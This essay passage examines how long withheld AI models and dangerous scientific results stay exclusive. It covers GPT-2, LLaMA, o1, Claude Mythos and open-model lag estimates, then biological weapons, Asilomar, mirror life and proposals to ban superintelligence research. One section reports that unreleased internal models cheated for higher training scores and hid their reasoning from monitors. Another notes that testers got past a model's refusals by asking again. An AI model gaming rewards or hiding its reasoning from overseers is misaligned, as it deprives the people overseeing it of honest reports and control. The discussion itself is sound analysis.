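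A related problem also led to a double discovery. At the start of December *Quanta Magazine* reported two proofs on the VP versus VNP conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI also separately found the weaknesses disclosed on 2 December.

GCHQ's mathematicians were three to seven years ahead of the academics. The AI companies appear to be only weeks, or at most months, apart, probably because they reach a similar level of ability at about the same time and then try their new models on the same famous problems. An estimate of how long a discovery will stay secret would therefore be too high if it treated the companies as independent.

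These cases may exaggerate how quickly a second group finds the same result. People notice when two laboratories solve a famous problem at about the same time, while a result that only one of them found gets less attention. A laboratory may also hurry to finish its proof when it hears that a rival is close. An obscure finding might stay known to only one group for much longer. But widely used cryptography is among the least obscure targets, and every large intelligence agency has a reason to attack it.

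One company therefore has little power to keep a mathematical secret of this importance. Two or three companies and a government can keep one as long as everyone else who could find it remains behind them. Reuters cites estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If the American companies made their discoveries in the summer, as VandeHei's account suggests, Chinese laboratories may already have models good enough to repeat them. A particular result could take longer to repeat, because finding an attack may require an unusual amount of computing power or a model trained specifically for mathematics, but it would be unwise to plan on a lead of several years.

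### Export rules and published research

Governments can also restrict knowledge through export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. However, American controls generally do not apply to published information or to basic research that scientists intend to publish. The government can stop a company from privately sending a method to a foreign customer, but the company can usually post the same method on the internet. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP used the exemption for published information by printing the program's source code as a book, which they could legally ship abroad and scan.

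The same gap appeared in the first American controls on AI weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted models whose weights were public. The next administration cancelled the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

A government can try to close the gap by treating publication as an export. The Netherlands did this in 2012, when it required Ron Fouchier to get a licence before he sent his revised H5N1 paper to *Science* in the United States. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed it, but an appeal court later set that judgment aside on procedural grounds. European rules exempt basic research and information already in the public domain, but a manuscript is not yet public when its author sends it to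 a foreign journal. If the American government tried this, it would face the arguments that Bernstein's lawyers made.

China's government has fewer legal obstacles of that kind, but its latest proposal also leaves the gap open. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would control the export of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover placing a restricted model on computers abroad, but would not cover foreigners' use of it through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New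 Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. Under the draft, a Chinese laboratory would need permission to share a method it had kept to itself, but not one it had already published.

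## How long have withheld AI models and methods stayed exclusive?

In the best-known cases, other groups took between a week and about two years to match a withheld AI model or method. The replication lags in this table start from the developer's announcement, because outsiders usually don't learn of a result before then. The true lags, counted from when the result first existed, were longer. OpenAI, for example, finished training its model GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023.

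| What the developer withheld | Announced | An equivalent in other hands | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI): training data and the weights of the larger versions | 14 February 2019 | Copy by two Brown University graduates, 22 August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI): weights | 28 May 2020 | AI21's Jurassic-1, 11 August 2021; BLOOM, with open weights, 12 July 2022 | 14 months; 25 months |
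| LLaMA (Meta): weights, except for approved researchers | 24 February 2023 | Leaked copy, 3 March 2023 | 1 week |
| o1 (OpenAI): weights, training method and full reasoning | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 4 months |

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

AI researchers used to publish their trained models routinely. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, compares their code to a biologist's laboratory notebook, because other scientists need it to repeat the experiment. OpenAI broke with this custom over GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It feared people would use GPT-2 for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it described the design in a paper but published only the smallest of four versions, which had less than a tenth as many weights as the largest. It released the second version in May 2019, the third in August and the largest on 5 November,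 while watching for misuse. This approach became known as staged release.

Other groups announced comparable models before November. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model as large as GPT-2 that they had trained to write fake news. They argued that defenders needed such a model. Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best other detector.

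In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July. After talking to OpenAI and others he decided not to, because he did not want to undermine the field's first attempt at caution. Seven weeks after his planned date, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown, published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. Their release fit Max More's prediction that somebody would always go ahead.

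By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had also given a few outside research groups early access to the larger versions. One group, at Cornell, asked people to rate the credibility of generated news articles out of 10. The largest version scored 6.91, the next largest, released in August, scored 6.72, and the one released in May scored 6.07, so from August OpenAI was withholding only a slight improvement. Another group, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, though OpenAI had not found any who did. The lack of known misuse is weak evidence that there was none, since readers may not notice good machine-written text. But OpenAI probably overestimated the danger, as the discoverers of the botulinum toxin had.

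GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2. OpenAI published the method in some detail but never released the weights, and sold access through an online interface. Shevlane treats this interface as a way to govern a model, because the developer can allow some uses, refuse others and change the rules as it learns more.

Companies in China and South Korea announced models of similar size for their own languages in the spring of 2021, and the Israeli company AI21 began selling access to an English one that August. No comparable weights were available to download until July 2022, when an international group of researchers published BLOOM, which still did worse than GPT-3 on many English tests. GPT-3 therefore has the longest lag in the table, even though its method was public. The main obstacles for others were the cost of computing and the engineering skill needed to train a model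 that large.

### A leak and a rediscovery

Meta tried tiered access for LLaMA, a family of models it offered to approved researchers. One of the smaller versions beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth as many weights. A week after the release, somebody posted the models' weights on the message board 4chan. Within ten more days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had LLaMA running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had retrained the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600.

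Vetting protects weights poorly because every approved person gets a complete copy. Suppose a developer sends the weights to 1,000 researchers, and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks them is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Customers who use a model through an interface never receive the weights, so they can't leak them, although a thief may still take the weights from the company. Meta let almost anyone download the next version of LLaMA that July, rather than trying again to limit it to researchers.

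OpenAI withheld more with o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and was much better than its predecessors at mathematics and programming. OpenAI sold access to it but kept the weights and the training method secret, and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. It did disclose that the method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It also published graphs showing that accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time to think. These disclosures were what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because a capable rival now knew which method to pursue and that it worked.

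DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published an equivalent model 130 days later, with its weights and a paper on the method. The main step is simple. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The trainer then scores each answer by how far its reward lies from the group's average:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

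If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this over many problems. This method alone raised an early version of R1 from 16 to 71 percent on an American mathematics competition exam, close to the 74 percent of an early o1. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

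A method that can be described in a paragraph is hard to keep exclusive once everyone knows it works. OpenAI said it suspected DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, so the rediscovery may not have been fully independent, but Moonshot, another Chinese company, described a similar method in the same week.

The method may have been easier to keep exclusive before OpenAI announced o1. In November 2023, Reuters reported that an internal OpenAI project called Q* could solve school mathematics problems. If Q* was a forerunner of o1, as many people believe, OpenAI had the beginnings of the method to itself for more than a year, mostly before the announcement.

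### How far open models trail the best closed ones

Several groups now measure the lag continuously by comparing open-weight models with closed ones that the public can use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model first matched an open model's score on an index of many tests to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. An estimate made on the day of a release therefore gives the lag at its smallest.

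Epoch AI uses its own index and averages the gap over several months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures ability by the length of task a model can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports hacking tests on 70 short problems and on simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

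| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, best open model | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
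| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

A lead of a few months matters more in AI than it would in a slower field. By Mozilla's figures, the length of the tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that the best closed model can do tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the open model can do a four-hour task, the closed one can do a task of about seven hours.

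Private tests probably measure a model's ability more accurately than public ones, because developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or accidentally, which inflates its score. The Chinese company Z.ai ranked its open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own engineering test. Overall, CAISI rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

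It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. In June 2026 Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended one trend line to project that the gap would reach zero on the day in its title. On that day Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Doubleword's own average gap across 18 sets of test results had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. AISI did find that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed, after being between six and ten months through most of 2025.

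The largest open models need more computing power than a home computer has. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. That lag is perhaps the better estimate for Joy's extreme individuals, at least those who will not rent a server. Renting is cheap, though. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

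These figures measure how quickly open models catch up with products on sale. They do not measure how long a company could keep an unsold ability to itself, because the makers of open models can learn from a product's answers. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general sale. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Access went to a consortium of technology companies, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity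 Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model, including what it could do. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published one for a model it was not selling.

Sixteen days later, on 23 April, OpenAI released a similar model, GPT-5.5, to paying customers. AISI counts both it and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in 16 days, so the two companies must have been working in parallel, as they later were on the mathematical proofs of that autumn. But attackers could not download GPT-5.5 and could only use it with OpenAI's safeguards in place.

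Open models took much longer. On 23 July the British and American testing institutes published their results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). In one test the institutes gave each model a known flaw and asked for a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to TechInformed. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone gave it access to the network.

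By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability, a smaller lag than in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the reason may be distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation can pass on general skill, but it would teach little about attacks if the other model refuses to write them. If this explanation is right, safeguards and restricted access slow imitators as well as users, which is a better result than the number of rivals alone would predict.

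In October the leading open model on Barry's index was GLM-5.3, which was level with the closed models of six or seven months earlier, around the time of Mythos Preview or slightly before. Anthropic's partners therefore had roughly half a year, and possibly longer, before anyone could download a comparable model. Landolt and colleagues assumed that fixing a flaw takes about 63 days on average, so half a year was enough to repair one that had already been found.

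But new flaws kept appearing, and a run of critical disclosures in late October became known as "Black October". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, saw this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he asked whether he had misjudged them. He also saw the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working. It is unclear how much of the trouble came from open models.

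Security fixes can help attackers. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A defender who uses a restricted model to find hundreds of flaws, and then fixes them in public, also gives attackers hints about those flaws. The defender's head start shrinks if the software maker is slow to deliver the fixes or users are slow to install them.

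Anthropic has since moved to two tiers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) explains that the two names belong to one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that want Mythos for defence or medical research have to apply. The company now withholds the model's most dangerous uses and sells the rest, which is close to the narrow limits Kurzweil wanted. This arrangement depends on the safeguards holding and on nobody stealing the weights.

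### Models kept inside the company

Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to withhold entire models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. The sources also said that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had learned to cheat for higher scores in training or to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

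OpenAI made its GPT-2 decision in 2019 because it worried about what strangers would do with the model. These employees worry partly about what a model itself will do, and withholding it gives little protection against that. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

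Nobody outside the companies can measure how far ahead their unreleased models are. If a company's unreleased model is four months ahead of its product, and the best open model is three months behind that product, the company's real lead over the public is seven months. Much of what the public knows about unreleased models comes from their results. One proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Keeping a model internal would restrict access only until a less cautious developer trained an equally capable one. Judging by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the nearest rival may already have done so.

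### Caution and commerce

A company that stops publishing may be protecting the public, its profits or both. OpenAI gave competition as one of its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. Because it sold the model to anyone who paid, keeping the method secret did a good deal to slow other developers but didn't stop malicious customers from using the model. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Mythos Preview, which is better evidence of caution, although announcing such a restriction also brings publicity. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and charities, has warned that a business might restrict its releases to protect intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility".

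The large laboratories have become less open. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT and almost every other language model. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the company would hold back papers until it had turned the work into products, according to The Washington Post. The next month, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, said in an interview that competition was the more important reason at the time. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on papers about generative AI that it considered strategic. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from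 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though some of the questions also changed.

Little of this amounts to the restraint Joy wanted. A six-month embargo on strategic papers holds back results that would help a competitor, whether or not they are dangerous, and may let through a dangerous result with no commercial value. It does show that companies can keep methods secret when they have a reason to. Joy expected commercial pressure to spread dangerous knowledge, but in AI it has also kept some of that knowledge hidden, at least from rivals who are not yet close enough to find the same thing.

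### Shared rules for publishing

In March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the company and the Partnership on AI held a dinner to discuss rules for publishing risky research. Guests played the review panel of an imaginary company with a risky result. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley) reports that they expected withholding to gain only "a few months or years", which has proved about right. Several also thought it easier to prevent misuse when designing a project than after finishing it, as the H5N1 board had concluded in 2012.

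An informal survey of 20 researchers after the dinner found no agreement on what the norm should be. Some favoured openness in almost all cases, some wanted review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. They did agree that any restrictions should follow rules common to all organisations. Leahy's case that summer showed why, since his restraint achieved little once two other people chose differently.

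The Partnership on AI later issued six recommendations for researchers, their managers, conferences and journals. It also listed ways to delay a release. A laboratory can publish in stages, commit to a date, or wait for an event, such as news that another group is close to the same result. The last option suits a field where rediscovery is quick, because keeping a result secret achieves little once a rival is about to publish. But it requires the laboratory to know what its rivals are doing.

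Like Shevlane and Dafoe, the Partnership doubted that AI researchers could simply copy the computer security practice of privately warning companies about flaws, because realistic fake videos exploit human eyesight and there is no company to warn about that. Private warnings work better for models that find software flaws, which is probably why Anthropic could rely on them with Mythos Preview.

Conferences tried a lighter approach. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a statement on the wider effects of their work, including harmful ones. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist. There is little evidence that either kept a dangerous method out of circulation. This is unsurprising because, as Shevlane describes, authors often post a paper online while a conference is still considering it, and conferences tolerate this. If the paper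 is then rejected, the authors lose some prestige but the paper stays online. Shevlane interviewed 42 people in the field between 2019 and 2021 and found minor successes in changing how researchers share their work, but slow progress overall and resistance from both researchers and their institutions.

Commercial secrecy has since restricted far more research than these rules did. It also weakened the rules, because a conference can't enforce them on a company that no longer needs to publish there.

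### The cost to outside researchers

Critics of secrecy argue that it harms people outside the companies who are trying to make AI safer. The Partnership on AI argues that openness lets outsiders catch errors, develop defences and prevent groupthink. Some safety research can't be done through an interface because the researcher has to examine or alter the model's weights. AISI says this is true of some of its own work. Secrecy also makes a company's warnings harder to judge. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, most outsiders could not try it, and *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) had to rely on public information.

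AISI replies that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses most of its means of stopping misuse. Safeguards hardly impeded AISI's tests of open models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Outside researchers can do a good deal with open models that are a few months old. For example, DeepSeek's R1 let them study full chains of reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden in o1.

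Older models are a poor substitute if the problem is new. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models are the ones that hide their reasoning or write misleading versions of it. Outsiders may have nothing comparable to study until someone publishes a model with the same fault, and by then the public will have it too. The critics are therefore most persuasive about the models that would be most dangerous to release. A company could answer much of their objection by letting independent researchers work on the weights under supervision, on its own machines. OpenAI took a step in this direction in 2019, when it gave outside groups the larger versions of GPT-2 before releasing them publicly. A similar arrangement now would need much tighter security, and companies would have to let the researchers publish unwelcome findings.

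## Has a field ever given up a dangerous line of research?

Joy had originally wanted nobody to do certain research at all, whereas someone who withholds a result still has it. His "shining example of relinquishment" was the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its work on them to defence. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and part of Fort Detrick, its main germ warfare laboratory, became a cancer research centre. Joy's explanation of the decision was roughly right. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, had argued that biological weapons added little to the American nuclear arsenal, and that developing them would show poorer countries how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

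The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Military planners doubted they could rely on weapons that take days to work and drift with the wind. In the same announcement, Nixon kept the country's nerve gas, which the army found more useful, and promised only not to use it first. The decision shows that a government can stop without waiting for its rivals when it expects to lose little.

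The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose. It does not ban research, so Joy's best precedent for limiting the pursuit of knowledge was an agreement to give up weapons. American laboratories went on studying how an attacker might use germs. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at Fort Detrick and concluded that an army vaccine researcher had sent them, though he died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, one of the extreme individuals Joy feared got his weapon from defensive work that the treaty permitted.

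The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes where scientists worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox and tried to make antibiotic-resistant germs. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists, including Meselson, found this plausible. Meselson later led the team that mapped where the victims had been and showed in 1994 that most had been downwind of the site.

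Outsiders learned the extent of the programme from people who left it, such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Joy wanted to model the inspections he proposed on this treaty, but the treaty had no inspections. He may have been thinking of the talks under way in Geneva in 2000 to add them. Those talks collapsed in July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

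The Soviet programme supports Max More's prediction that some capable group would ignore any limit, but Dyson was probably right that the United States was still safer for having given up its germ weapons. It suffered no Soviet germ attack, and a germ arsenal would probably have added little to its nuclear deterrent. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who emigrated in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme, and they might also have convinced its scientists that the United States had really stopped.

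### Asilomar

In 1974, biologists came closer to what Joy wanted when they stopped some of their own experiments before anyone had been hurt. They had just learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In a letter to *Science* that July, Berg and ten others asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make new toxins, or DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours.

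The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with rules. Experiments that looked more dangerous required stricter containment, and risky ones also required bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as splicing genes from the most dangerous pathogens. The pause, which nobody is known to have broken, had lasted seven months from the letter's publication. Dyson's figure of ten months counts from the meeting where the scientists behind the letter agreed on the pause.

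This was possible partly because few laboratories had the skill and the enzymes to do the experiments, and most of them depended on grants from a few public bodies, which could cut off anyone who disobeyed. Genentech, the first company founded on gene-splicing, did not exist until 1976, so nobody was losing sales. The people asking for the pause were also leaders of the field who were giving up their own experiments, which made them hard to dismiss.

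The pause was short because the scientists who had called for it wanted to resume their work. They had called the meeting to find a safe way to continue, and they feared that politicians would write harsher rules if scientists did not agree on their own. Their specific worry was that bacteria would escape from a laboratory, which they could address with engineering. The NIH turned the Asilomar principles into rules for its grant holders in 1976 and began relaxing them within three years, as evidence grew that most of the work was safer than scientists had thought.

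Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for delaying research until someone has worked out how to do it safely, but it offers little evidence about whether a field would give research up. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists were then starting to use gene-splicing to make weapons, and a voluntary pause among academics would not have stopped them.

### Mirror life

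The best current example of relinquishment concerns mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Many biological molecules can take two forms, like left and right gloves, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria mostly recognise their targets by shape. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little resistance, and spread through soil and sea with few natural enemies. Nobody has made one yet, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to in the next 10 to 30 years.

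In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed they would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for such work. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, describes their warning. Some of the 38 had wanted to build mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards one and stopped.

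Most scientists who have spoken publicly accept the warning. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Ireland adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium in 2025, but it can only advise governments. Some of the scientists are pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions on the research (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*).

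The debate now is over how far short of a living mirror cell research should stop. Chemists already make mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machine that assembles proteins in a cell. It is an example of Kurzweil's entanglement problem, because it would make mirror drugs much cheaper to produce but is also one of the largest missing parts of a mirror bacterium. A rule that banned only the finished organism would hinder medicine almost not at all, but it would let research continue to a point where a careless laboratory might need only a few more steps to make one.

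Existing regulations may also miss mirror bacteria. In *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, Tucholski (2026) draws on a US National Academies report to argue that oversight based on particular organisms and genetic sequences fits synthetic cells badly, and that regulators should look at what a system can do. A mirror bacterium would be an extreme example, because it could be a mirror-image copy of a familiar, harmless gut microbe and be dangerous only because of its handedness.

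In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND's Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States renounce mirror life even if it suspects another country of pursuing it. Nixon took the same position on biological weapons, but the case for it is stronger with mirror life. A mirror bacterium would threaten the country that made it as much as any other, so a second country would gain nothing by making its own, and More's warning about falling behind does not apply. Renunciation could still fail if someone disbelieves the scientists, expects to control the organism, or wants it as a weapon, and Kalra and colleagues consider all of these possible.

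They also reject secrecy, which they call "infeasible and destabilizing", because the materials and skills are available around the world and a hidden programme would make rivals suspicious. The 38 scientists took the same view when they published a long technical report with their warning. The report was an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, since a would-be attacker could learn from it where to look. But the members of a field cannot agree to avoid something they have not heard of, and here that outweighed the case for secrecy.

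Restraint has been easy so far because nobody can build a mirror cell. It will be tested when a laboratory is only a year or two from building one. RAND notes that some laboratories have already named a viable mirror cell as a goal.

### Proposals to stop work on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Berg's letter also called for waiting until a condition was met, but his colleagues had a plan to meet it within months.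 The signatories of the 2025 statement had no such plan, and they did not say who would detect or punish violations.

A draft treaty published that November fills in those details. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons to propose a moratorium on dangerous AI development. The 2025 draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits both the computing power used for training and research that makes training more efficient.

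The treaty would forbid any new training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and officials would have to approve and monitor any run above 10^22. Training some of the models already in use took more than 10^24 operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 of these chips together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

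Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they defend it with a calculation. Better methods have cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^24/3^*t* after *t* years, which falls to 10^22 after about 4.2 years. At that point a group with 16 unmonitored chips could train in a week a model that would now take it two years. The trend might slow once nobody could test new ideas on a large scale, so four years may be too short, but a limit on computing power still weakens every year that research on methods continues.

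The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research on ways to train it outside monitored facilities, and the design of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. An international office would decide which restricted research governments must monitor and which they must prevent. The draft explicitly bars countries from teaching or publishing prohibited research, or helping with it in any other way. This goes beyond anything Joy proposed in 2000, because it combines relinquishing research with censoring whatever researchers find anyway.

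Researchers who stumbled on a forbidden result would have to report it through a secure channel, and their government would pass the report to the international office. That would create a new danger, because the office would hold a collection of the most useful forbidden ideas and every member country would have a representative there.

To detect violations, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and sit in on high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The Soviet case supports this, since defectors exposed Biopreparat after satellites and spies had failed to show its full extent. But Biopreparat also shows that a determined government can keep many people quiet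 for years, and according to the draft, a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

A country that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice. But the treaty's governing council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve it by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratories, much as the Soviet Union could have blocked a complaint in the Security Council. To compensate, the draft would let both countries run their own intelligence operations and see everything the inspectors collect.

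Each country would set its own penalties for researchers, severe enough to deter them. If a government or company persisted, members could use sanctions against it, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on data centres. These measures are the hardest part to believe, because few governments would carry out a threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, and if the United States or China left the treaty, nobody else could force it back.

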